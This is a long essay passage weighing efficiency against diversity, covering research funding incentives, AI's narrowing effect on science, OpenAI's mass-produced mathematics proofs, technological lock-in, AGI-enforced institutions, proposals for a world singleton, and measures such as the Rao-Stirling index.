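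*Incentives and Creativity*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. It gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier records resembled the investigators'. After appointment, the investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier paper. A funder who rewarded a high average and punished failure would have discouraged the behaviour that led to the most-cited papers.

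This study is better evidence of causation than any of the trends, because it follows similar people before and after their funding changed. But the institute didn't choose its investigators at random. Its panel may have noticed promise that publication records didn't show, and the institute gave them money and prestige as well as time. The investigators were also some of the best young biologists in the country, so five years of funding with room for failure might do much less for an average laboratory.

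Florian Ederer and Manso (2013) randomly assigned people to one of three pay schemes in an experiment where each participant ran an imaginary lemonade stand for twenty rounds. Participants could keep adjusting a mediocre recipe near a business district or try other locations, one of which was much better. One group received half the profits from all twenty rounds, another received half the profits from only the last ten, and the third received a fixed wage. The group paid only for the last ten rounds explored more and found the best location more often than the other groups. Because assignment was random, the experiment shows that the pay scheme caused the difference, though only among students doing a simulated task.

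Too much slack can hinder innovation, as can too little, according to Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati (1996). For *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* they surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies. They asked managers how badly output would suffer if everyone had to spend a tenth of their time on unrelated work, or if the budget fell by a tenth. The less harm a manager expected, the more slack the department was judged to have. Departments with a moderate amount reported more valuable innovations than those with very little or a great deal. Nohria and Gulati suggested that people without slack lack the resources to experiment, while people with too much lose the discipline to drop bad projects.

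The pattern is plausible, but a single survey cannot establish it as a causal law. The same managers reported both the slack and the innovations, and a department with a successful product may get slack as a reward. Even if the inverted U is real, the director could not tell from it whether she had too much slack or too little. She could find out by restoring the Friday seminar for a few years, if she had some way to recognise a good result.

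### Scientists who use AI

Artificial intelligence may be raising each scientist's output, which decades of pressure to publish apparently did not do. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The team included Evans, who had studied crowded fields with Chu. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. Most of these papers used older methods such as image-recognition networks, and chatbots appeared only in the last few years.

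Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of batches of AI papers with that of other papers. The spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. They think AI draws scientists to subjects that already have plenty of data.

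The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers, which made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. Papers that share any one method, such as X-ray crystallography, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. If scientists used AI for additional projects and kept their old ones, the overall range could even have grown.

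The threefold difference in output may also partly reflect who counts as a user. Suppose one paper in a hundred involves AI purely by chance. Someone who writes ten papers then has about a 10 per cent chance of using it at least once, and someone who writes thirty has a 26 per cent chance, so prolific scientists would be more likely to count as users even if AI did not raise their output. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully identify what causes what.

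AI teams also had fewer junior scientists, 1.99 on average compared with 2.89 in other teams. In March's model, newcomers brought back answers that everyone else had dropped, so a laboratory that replaced its students with software might lose that benefit as well as cheap labour.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found a more favourable result. Papers that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and two of citation impact. The benefit depended on how scientists used AI, and work that adapted it to the needs of a field scored especially well on novelty and impact. Both studies can be right. If a hundred laboratories each used AI to predict the shape of a protein nobody had examined before, every paper would report something new, but they would all be on the same topic.

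A shared tool can improve each person's work while making the whole collection less varied. In a randomised experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who could get ideas from a language model wrote short stories that readers judged more creative, on average, than those by writers without one, but the stories were also more similar to one another. The effect may be weaker in science, because researchers have more ways than fiction writers to discover that an idea is bad.

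### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Hao and colleagues left out mathematics, where AI has since gone from helping researchers to producing its own results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

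OpenAI's released results seem to be spread across mathematics rather than concentrated on one topic. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, and other manuscripts deal with geometry, algebra and number theory. But this range reflects the problems the model received. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it tried about 4,000 and claimed results on 372, or roughly 9 per cent. A system that answers questions from every branch of mathematics might still contribute few new questions. However, some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they seemed too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of.

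Four days after OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, Leech and colleagues reported that 42 per cent of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and repaired fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same 42 per cent figure and quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. There seems to be no independent count of the results that mathematicians have confirmed since then.

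A computer-checked proof in Lean shows only that a formal statement follows from the rules, so a person still has to check that the statement says what everyone meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes to contradict it. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

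In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had already found a mismatch between the solution's Lean proof and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the model may have found two different proofs.

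Checking is now the slow part of the work. If an expert needed a month to check each of the 216 or so groups without a Lean proof, she would need eighteen years to check them all. The model produced them with the equivalent of less than a month of ChatGPT Pro. Mathematics now produces far more theorems per hour, but the improvement is much smaller if we count only theorems that somebody has checked and understood. Some of the extra output even gets in the way, as it does in Chu and Evans's crowded fields.

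Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Funders would then have a record of how often long shots fail, which Flexner's stories did not include.

One of the results concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, reported that mathematicians had not yet verified the proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had spared him several technical difficulties in his own work, though he didn't know whether anyone understood it. In the same article, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said the purpose of mathematics had always been to build structures and understand them, not just to prove results.

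Caraiani's view is close to Moulines's, since when nobody can follow a proof, people learn that the result is true but not why. This lack of understanding may be temporary, because OpenAI says it will fund workshops on its major results, and mathematicians have often spent decades simplifying proofs that only a few experts could read at first.

Even a proof that everyone understood would not replace the search for it. A theorem about abstract geometry may have no practical use, much like research done out of curiosity. But the model need not have been curious, and the company had commercial reasons to publish even if the theorem had no practical use. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the results could help OpenAI before its planned stock-market launch.

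The essay also describes a senior mathematician who found that the model had solved one of his favourite problems. He tried to read the paper but couldn't understand it. He can still work on the problem for pleasure, as people still play chess although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But a university pays him partly for new theorems, and if it can get those from a machine, it may stop paying for his time. He would then have to do mathematics in his spare time, as William Jones did with Sanskrit in Calcutta when his court wasn't sitting.

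## Whether a narrowed future could be reversed or prevented

If universities stopped paying for research in mathematics, they could reverse the decision after a year just by sending out new contracts. After fifty years, few people would know how to supervise a student, and anyone with the talent would have trained for something else. The first university to resume the research would then have to pay to rebuild the profession, even though nobody had banned mathematics.

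### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models how a choice can become hard to undo even when nobody enforces it. In the model, people choose one after another between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose users arrive in random order. Half prefer technology A to technology B by 4 units, and half prefer B to A by 2. Each adopter adds 0.5 units to the value of the technology they choose. Users who prefer A will switch to B once B leads by more than 8 adopters (4/0.5), because the lead then outweighs their preference. Users who prefer B will switch to A once A leads by more than 4. Until then, users follow their own preferences, and the lead moves randomly. Eventually, enough users of one kind arrive close together to push the lead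 past one of the thresholds. After that, everyone chooses the leading technology, so its lead keeps growing.

With these numbers, the market tips after 45 choices on average. A wins about 64 per cent of the time, because the people who like it are harder to draw away from it. An economist who knew everyone's tastes could calculate those odds but could not predict the winner, which depends on who happens to arrive early.

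The worse technology can win. Suppose now that all users are alike. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 8 and gains 0.5. The first user picks A because it is worth more, and so does everyone after her. After a hundred adopters A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 58. A subsidy of a little over 2 would have persuaded the first user to choose B, and after five adopters B would have needed no further subsidy. After a hundred people have adopted A, the subsidy has to exceed 12 to persuade the next user to choose B.

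An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), applies this to a government that wants to keep both road and rail freight healthy. A small subsidy won't revive whichever has fallen behind, and a large one may drive out the other. The problem arises only where adoption makes a technology better or cheaper. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as good dam sites run out, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market.

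Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars arrive before anyone has settled which side of the road to use. Once most drivers keep left, nobody can safely change sides alone, but a government can move everyone together. Sweden did this on 3 September 1967, when it switched from left to right in a single morning. In a referendum twelve years earlier, 83 per cent of voters had opposed the change.

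### QWERTY and its critics

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous supposed case of a bad technology winning in this way. The economic historian Paul David made it well known in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the typebars would jam less often. As Arthur tells it, employers then bought machines with this QWERTY layout, typists learned it, and teachers taught it. Later machines didn't have the same jamming problem, and in the 1930s August Dvorak designed a layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

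Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on studies of this kind. In a 1956 test for the American government, Earle Strong retrained ten QWERTY typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed more than 25 four-hour days of practice to regain their old speed. When Strong then gave further training to them and to a group of QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved more. Dvorak's supporters distrust Strong too, so the size of any advantage remains uncertain.

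Their economic objection is stronger. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large office could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit, whatever other offices did. Someone who owns a much better technology can also give it away to early users and charge later ones. Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology or controls its price, so his mathematics is still correct, but it describes markets poorly where somebody does. Anyone can now switch a computer to Dvorak's layout in seconds for free, and few people do.

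But much of what people do for its own sake has no owner. A free Sunday is worth more when friends are free too. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) found that even unemployed Americans felt better at weekends. If one employer after another moves to Sunday shifts, each remaining free Sunday is worth a little less, and the next worker will give hers up for less extra pay. No company can buy back the shared day and sell it at a profit. Liebowitz and Margolis's solution is therefore unavailable in some of the cases that matter most to critics of optimisation.

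### When a society loses the alternative

A technology that loses out in a market can still survive in a museum, but a society may also lose the knowledge of how to make it. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, most skilled people among the Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and they went without both for about forty years, although either would have helped them find food. They relearned these skills when Inuit from around Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them.

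People can sometimes relearn a lost practice from books rather than from neighbours who still practise it. Around 1900, people revived Hebrew as a first language after some seventeen centuries in which no children had grown up speaking it as one. They could do this because Jews had kept reading, praying and writing in it. Nobody can revive a language that died before anyone recorded it. Skill at running a seminar probably falls between these two cases, since people can read about seminars but mostly learn by sitting in one.

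Outsiders also give people something to compare their own society with. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because nobody could see a better way of life abroad. It could also stop innovating without falling behind anyone. Its officials could then simply avoid all change, which is easier than judging which changes might threaten them.

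### Institutions that could keep their goals

Even a government without rivals would have to survive changes of leadership. Leaders die, and their successors disagree with them. Written instructions help, but people lose them and argue about what they meant.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove these obstacles. With it, people could build an institution that competently pursued almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The systems would not age, and their operators could copy them and, if one drifted, reset it to an earlier state.

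Error correction explains why the claimed periods are so long. Suppose an institution keeps copies of its goals in separate places, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a given year. Every year a program compares them and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. The chance that most copies go wrong in the same year is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 2 billion with eleven.

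The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for fires and faulty disks but less so for misunderstandings. Identical machines may all misread a clause in the same way, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error. New circumstances are also hard to write rules for. An instruction to protect the family doesn't specify whether two hundred copies of one uploaded person are a family. The institution could ask a copy of its founder, but the founder may never have had an opinion. Resetting a system that has drifted would also erase whatever it had learned since.

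William MacAskill makes a broader case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which answers the objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade, with the possible exception of extinction. His own summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists other mechanisms besides institutions that AGI enforces. Power could become concentrated worldwide. The first settlers of space could keep what they claim, the first immortal rulers could keep their posts, and people could design new beings, or alter themselves, to want a particular future. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that people alive today will see such mechanisms, though he isn't very confident that these events will occur.

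None of these mechanisms has to be perfect at first. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe a group holding power long enough to find better ways of keeping it. If a regime has a one in a thousand chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting ten thousand years is less than 1 in 20,000. But if the yearly risk halves every century, the total risk stays small enough that the regime has an 82 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. These figures are invented, and the argument depends on the risk continuing to fall. It may rise instead if the regime grows complacent or its security service grows ambitious.

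### How lasting arrangements have ended

Attempts to make a way of life permanent have a poor record. In 1929 the Soviet government abolished the shared weekend so that factories could run every day. Workers got one day off in five on staggered schedules, so husbands and wives often had different days off. People complained that a holiday alone was no holiday, and machines broke down because nobody felt responsible for them. Stalin's officials could punish people who complained, but they still needed the machines to work. The government brought back a common rest day in 1931 and Sunday in 1940.

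The Soviet state changed partly because its leaders died. After three elderly leaders died in under two and a half years, the Communist Party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 by its ordinary procedures, and within seven years the country no longer existed. In East Germany, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The authorities had assembled many police and soldiers, who did not shoot.

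New discoveries can also upset an arrangement that looks permanent. Farming dominated most of the world for thousands of years before industry transformed the societies that depended on it. Those societies did not go back to foraging, so people can escape a narrowed life without recovering the old one. Nielsen expects new knowledge to keep disturbing any scientifically capable civilisation. The effects of outside shocks are less predictable. After the Black Death killed a third or more of the population in much of Europe, English labourers won higher wages and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords later tightened serfdom.

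These cases are good reasons to expect reversal in a world like the present one, but weaker evidence about a world where the rulers never die, machines do the policing and there are no neighbours. Discovery might fail too. Assadi points out that technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to remove every slightly unprofitable practice. If technology stopped changing, the same practices could stay advantageous indefinitely, and competition would have enough time to remove the others.

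Permanent narrowing would probably require several of these conditions together. A tyranny with immortal rulers could still lose to a freer neighbour, and a world state could change when its founders died. That makes permanence less likely than many warnings imply. However, a single technology such as AGI might bring about several of them at once, so multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities could greatly understate the danger.

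### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi is less concerned about a tyrant imposing the future he chooses than about an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The definition refers to people who hold power before the competition reshapes the world. In the Hear This Idea interview, he explains that beings shaped by the process may well like the result, so asking them afterwards would prove little. An evolutionary future could turn out to be good. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly disappointed and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

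Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- "A world government might ban militarily or economically advantageous practices", so that leaders' choices, and not competitive pressure, determine the future.
- "Strong multilateral coordination" might let states or other actors jointly prevent steps that are advantageous but that they don't want.
- "Strong defensive advantage might allow local authorities to ignore competitive pressures", so that a community could keep a costly way of life without losing out to its rivals.

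If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these three conditions, it must be at least as probable as all three being missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government. If there is no world government, she sees a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination, and if there is neither, a 50 per cent chance of no strong defensive advantage. She should then put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21 per cent or more, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident of each condition, or almost certain of one. Assadi gives no figures of his own, but argues that dismissing the possibility takes a good deal of confidence.

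Assadi's lower bound fails if competition is too weak to decide the outcome by itself. Alder and Birch, the two towns that reinvest different shares of their surplus, might both survive because heirs keep moving to Birch. He also warns that meeting a condition only makes choice possible. For example, a world government might collapse or use its powers for something else.

Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone who took another boat's spot would soon be found by that boat's owner. Assadi also mentions the international campaign against CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. That campaign was easier than most because a few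 companies made most of the CFCs and substitutes soon became available.

A treaty to protect leisure or slow down AI would be harder to check. Countries may hide their strength, and they cannot easily commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed land. The land makes the first country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more next year. One proposal is for countries to put large sums in escrow and lose them if they cheat. Another is for rivals to build machines together that enforce the treaty, but the software could contain a hidden flaw. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking software for checking nuclear warheads, and the winner's program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

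Some foragers, including those on the Andaman Islands, held out against farmers for thousands of years because the farmers couldn't reach them by sea. Some writers hope space will offer similar protection. A group could compete as hard as everyone else until it was out of reach, and then live as it liked. But it would have to keep its original wishes through a long period of competition that rewarded different ones.

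### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom proposed a more direct remedy in the 2004 essay that described his two dystopias, but first considered preventing beings without hobbies or consciousness from appearing. He rejected this because new kinds of mind could emerge through learning and enhancement, and stopping that might require a society where nobody could experiment. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves.

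He preferred to change which ways of life succeed. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that keep their own interests. He thought this better than a ban, since people could still outsource the tasks where outsourcing helped most. He would also tolerate purely productive agents that stayed in their own niche, because their work might make everyone richer.

The tax could be small for Alder and Birch. Alder grows at 3.0 per cent a year and Birch at 2.7. If Alder gives Birch 0.15 per cent of its wealth each year while the towns are equally rich, both grow at 2.85 per cent and Birch's share stops falling.

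A third town, Cedar, starts with the same wealth but lies outside the tax and grows at 3.0 per cent. After a thousand years, Alder and Birch's combined share of the three towns' wealth has fallen from two thirds to 31 per cent. Cedar may then be strong enough to impose its own rules, or Alder may stop paying long before that. This is why Bostrom thought only a singleton, which would have no outside competitors, could control the process.

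Bostrom's singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a very powerful machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It could have few laws and leave people free to experiment, as long as it could step in if something threatened its constitution.

### The danger in the remedy

A weak authority can't hold back competition, but one strong enough to tax every competitor can also tax its critics, and it could make its own mistakes permanent. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might increase the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime. Assadi thinks this danger is a reason for great caution about promoting world government.

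Officials could make these mistakes without being cruel. To subsidise activities that people do for their own sake, they must decide what qualifies. If they pay for hours of music, Birch's musicians have a reason to play whatever fills an hour most easily. If a committee judges the music instead, people will write what they think the committee wants. Something as unpromising as the laboratory's Friday seminar might never qualify. The singleton could then preserve a few recognised pastimes and still leave life narrow, with no neighbouring society to show people what was missing.

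A constitution can fix a few rules to keep the rest open. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity, but legislators have amended much of the rest. A singleton, such as a world state, could similarly guarantee free speech, elections and the right to leave. The guarantee would work only while courts, police and officials obeyed it. A world state would have no neighbours to notice if they stopped, as Germany does, so the people inside it would have to notice themselves.

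Efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may also achieve little. Assadi notes that people who worry most about competition tend to think leaders have little control over history, which should make them doubt their own plans too. Still, a government may be able to influence competition for fifty years even if it can do nothing about it over a million years.

### Remedies that need less power

Laws on working time already restrain competition among workers to put in longer hours. The European Union's rules, first agreed in 1993, limit the average working week to 48 hours and guarantee four weeks' paid leave, although countries may let individuals opt out of the weekly limit. In a study of large American law firms, Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor (1996) found that young lawyers worked longer than they wanted because partners treated long hours as evidence of commitment. If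 a limit applies to everyone, leaving work on time no longer makes anyone look less committed than their colleagues.

Such limits protect free time however people use it, so officials don't have to decide what counts as play. Parliament can repeal them if they prove a mistake, but it can also do so under pressure from firms whose foreign rivals work longer hours. The limits would do little if AI replaced workers altogether, since people without jobs would already have free time but might lack the income to enjoy it.

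Research funds can protect curiosity in a similar way. All Souls College in Oxford, founded in 1438, has almost never taught undergraduates. It supports scholars from its endowment, so it can survive even if rivals publish more papers. But a fund that spends its whole return doesn't grow, and if the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the fund's relative size halves every 35 years. A fund that earns 5 per cent after inflation can keep pace by spending only 3 per cent. Its trustees could still start judging scholars by how many papers they publish, and a government could take the money, as Henry VIII did when he closed about 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540, some of them far older than All Souls.

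Partial measures like these mostly delay the effects of competition. If they reduced the growth gap between Alder and Birch from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points, Birch would take about 690 years to fall to half of Alder's wealth instead of 230. That would give people centuries more to learn whether the danger was real without giving anyone control of the world, even if competition still prevailed in the end.

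### Many societies under one set of rules

Having many jurisdictions protects variety by letting communities make different rules. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes utopia as a framework for many different communities that people can join or found. Ramsahoye (2026) updates the idea for a world with AGI in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*. He describes societies by how well their cultures keep their character and how freely people and ideas cross their borders.

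| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their character | Enclosure: many separate societies that nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: many distinct societies, with movement between them |
| Cultures lose their character | Collapse: societies stagnate without outside help | Takeover: one culture replaces the others |

He wants the top right-hand corner. His design includes a democratic world federation, legal rights to enter and leave societies, and a way for dissatisfied groups to found new ones. He thinks charter cities are the nearest existing model for founding new societies. AIs would represent each culture in a kind of parliament, and the federation would restrain cultures that tried to take over the rest.

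Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the essay, describes what he calls the symmetry problem. A community that filters information and closes its borders protects its culture from outsiders, but also traps its members and keeps out criticism. If it opens up, a more attractive or aggressive culture may replace its own. Aggarwal thinks the design depends on defences that block only hostile influence, and he leaves open whether anyone could build them.

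Free movement can also reduce variety, even without an aggressor. The girl who left her mountain valley to study nursing exercised the right to leave that Ramsahoye wants to guarantee, and her language lost a speaker. The design also faces the dilemma of protection. Ramsahoye prefers voluntary cooperation, but he would allow the federation to intervene non-violently against a society that imprisons its members. If defences proved too weak, he would exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. Whoever decides which cultures count as expansionist would hold much of the power that made a singleton dangerous.

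The Amish show how a more modest arrangement works. They limit cars, electricity and schooling by common agreement, while the United States protects their farms. Their numbers have grown to about 400,000, so living less productively has not made them disappear. But they depend on a much larger society that chooses to tolerate them, and on most of their children staying. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade (at about fourteen). The ruling helps the community survive but makes leaving harder for a child who wants to be a doctor. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children in the case had told the court what she wanted.

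## How to weigh efficiency against diversity

In the Amish schooling case, the Supreme Court had to weigh the survival of a way of life against a child's chance of becoming a doctor, with no common unit for comparing them. Funders and governments face milder versions of this problem when they choose between backing only what works best now and keeping alternatives going. They can settle more of these choices by calculation than people might expect, if they agree on what they want.

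### Variety, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), the science policy researcher Andy Stirling divides diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly they are spread) and disparity (how different they are). Ecologists often just count species, and American competition authorities measure how evenly firms share a market. Neither measure reflects how different the species or firms are.

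The number of kinds also depends on what people call them. In one of Stirling's examples, an electricity system runs on equal amounts of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas. He considers it less diverse than a system that runs on coal, nuclear power and renewables, even though it has more kinds of fuel. Lignite is usually another name for brown coal, so even the count of four is doubtful.

Stirling's own measure takes each pair of kinds and multiplies the difference between them (d) by the share of the total that each one has (p). It then adds up the pairs:

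D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

People call this the Rao-Stirling index, because the statistician C. R. Rao had published essentially the same sum in 1982. Suppose the laboratory director's staff spend a third of their time on each of two yeast proteins and a third on a soil fungus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the yeast projects differ from each other by 0.2, and each differs from the fungus project by 0.9. The product of each pair of shares is 1/9, so D is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/9, or about 0.22. The average difference between two randomly chosen hours of the laboratory's work is twice that, or about 0.44.

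| The laboratory's work | Projects | D |
|---|---|---|
| Two yeast proteins and the fungus, equal time | 3 | 0.22 |
| The same three, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the time | 3 | 0.12 |
| Three yeast proteins, equal time | 3 | 0.07 |
| Seven yeast proteins, equal time | 7 | 0.09 |

Seven yeast projects are much less diverse on this measure than two yeast projects and a fungus. Stirling wanted a measure that, for given differences, was highest when every kind had an equal share, but in this example D is highest when the fungus gets about 47 per cent of the time, because the two yeast projects partly duplicate each other. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, criticises the index for mixing variety with balance and proposes measuring the three parts separately on scales from zero to one.

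A yeast specialist might also say that the two proteins differ by 0.6, which would raise D to 0.27. Stirling offers the formula so that people can see how their assumptions affect the answer, and he doesn't think there is one correct set of differences.

He also shows how to combine diversity with performance. In a simple version, the director takes the average performance of her projects, weighted by their shares, and adds δ × D, where δ is how much she cares about diversity. Suppose her whole staff could publish ten papers a year on yeast or six on the fungus. If δ is below about 4.4, she should drop the fungus. If δ is 10, the fungus should get 28 per cent of the time, and if δ is 20, 39 per cent. The fungus's share never reaches half, because an even split gives the most diversity and the fungus yields fewer papers.

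The formula doesn't determine what δ should be. But if one colleague wants to give the fungus nothing and another wants to give it 39 per cent, they can at least use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the likely papers, how different the fungus is, or δ. A funder can sometimes also work out what diversity is worth from her other goals.

### When only the best result matters

Suppose a funder backs ten attempts to make a vaccine and will use only the best one. The quality of each vaccine follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation s. If the projects are independent, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.54s above the mean.

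Suppose instead that all ten teams use the same method, which gives their results a correlation of 0.75. Three quarters of the variance then comes from factors that affect every team alike, such as whether the method works at all, and picking the best team can't improve those. The other quarter has a standard deviation of √0.25 × s, or half of s, so the expected best is only about 0.77s above the mean. Using the same method is better only if it raises the mean by more than 0.77s. With a mean of 100 and an s of 10, it has to raise the average vaccine to nearly 108 to match the expected best from independent projects.

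| Number of projects | Expected best if independent | Expected best with correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s above the mean | 0.42s above the mean |
| 10 | 1.54s above the mean | 0.77s above the mean |
| 100 | 2.51s above the mean | 1.25s above the mean |

Three independent projects can be expected to produce a better vaccine than ten similar ones, so in this case diversity is the more efficient choice. A funder who wanted to save money could cancel seven of the ten, as long as the three she kept were independent of one another.

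She also has to be able to identify the best vaccine. If her test has a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, choosing among ten independent projects gains her 0.77s instead of 1.54s. The argument doesn't hold if the average matters instead of the best, as it does for a funder who pays per paper.

If the worst result is what matters, diversity becomes a disadvantage. Suppose a government runs ten laboratories that store dangerous viruses, and one leak would be about as bad as ten. The worst of ten independent laboratories will on average be 1.54s below the mean for safety, and the worst of ten similar ones only 0.77s below. The government should therefore make them alike, even if that doesn't improve their average safety.

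### Waiting for evidence

Suppose the valley has to choose between Alder's hard-working way of life and Birch's more leisurely one, and nobody can undo the choice later. Each is equally likely to be the better one. The better one will be worth 100 and the other 40, so choosing now is worth 70 on average. If people keep both towns going until they know which way of life is better, they get 100 minus whatever they lose by waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if they lose less than 30. The losses come partly from running two sets of schools and leaving half the valley in the worse town in the meantime.

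The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this kind of argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a canyon wild can still build a dam there in ten years, but building the dam destroys the wild canyon for good. Arrow and Fisher showed that a government that expects to learn more about the benefits should be more reluctant to build than a comparison of average benefits would suggest, even if it isn't averse to risk. They called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value".

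Their argument supports choosing whatever people can reverse, which need not mean keeping everything. If Birch's people could start working harder at any time, while Alder's could never recover the festivals, the valley could adopt Birch's way now, without maintaining two towns, and switch later if it turned out to be worse.

The gain from waiting shrinks quickly as the evidence becomes less reliable. If the evidence points to the better way of life with probability q, the expected result is 40 + 60q, before subtracting any losses from the delay. At 80 per cent reliability, that result is 88, and waiting is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 18. At 60 per cent the limit is 6, and at 50 per cent the evidence is no better than a coin toss.

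A council that already feels sure may have no reason to wait for more evidence. Suppose its members are 90 per cent confident that Alder's way is better. Evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time could not change their decision, because even if it favoured Birch, they would still think Alder's way about 69 per cent likely to be better. They should commit at once, unless they are overconfident, as people often are about their own way of life.

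Evidence about ways of life is likely to be poor for a similar reason. If people in each town mostly like what they grew up with, the council will learn very little by asking them how satisfied they are. People who have lived in both towns can give better evidence, but the valley will have such people only while both towns exist and anyone can move between them.

Waiting can also be dangerous, as it is for MacAskill's climber on the cliff. Even for perfect evidence, the council should wait only if the chance of a disaster destroying the whole valley before the evidence arrives is below 30 per cent. For evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is about 20 per cent.

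### Efficiency and resilience in ecosystems

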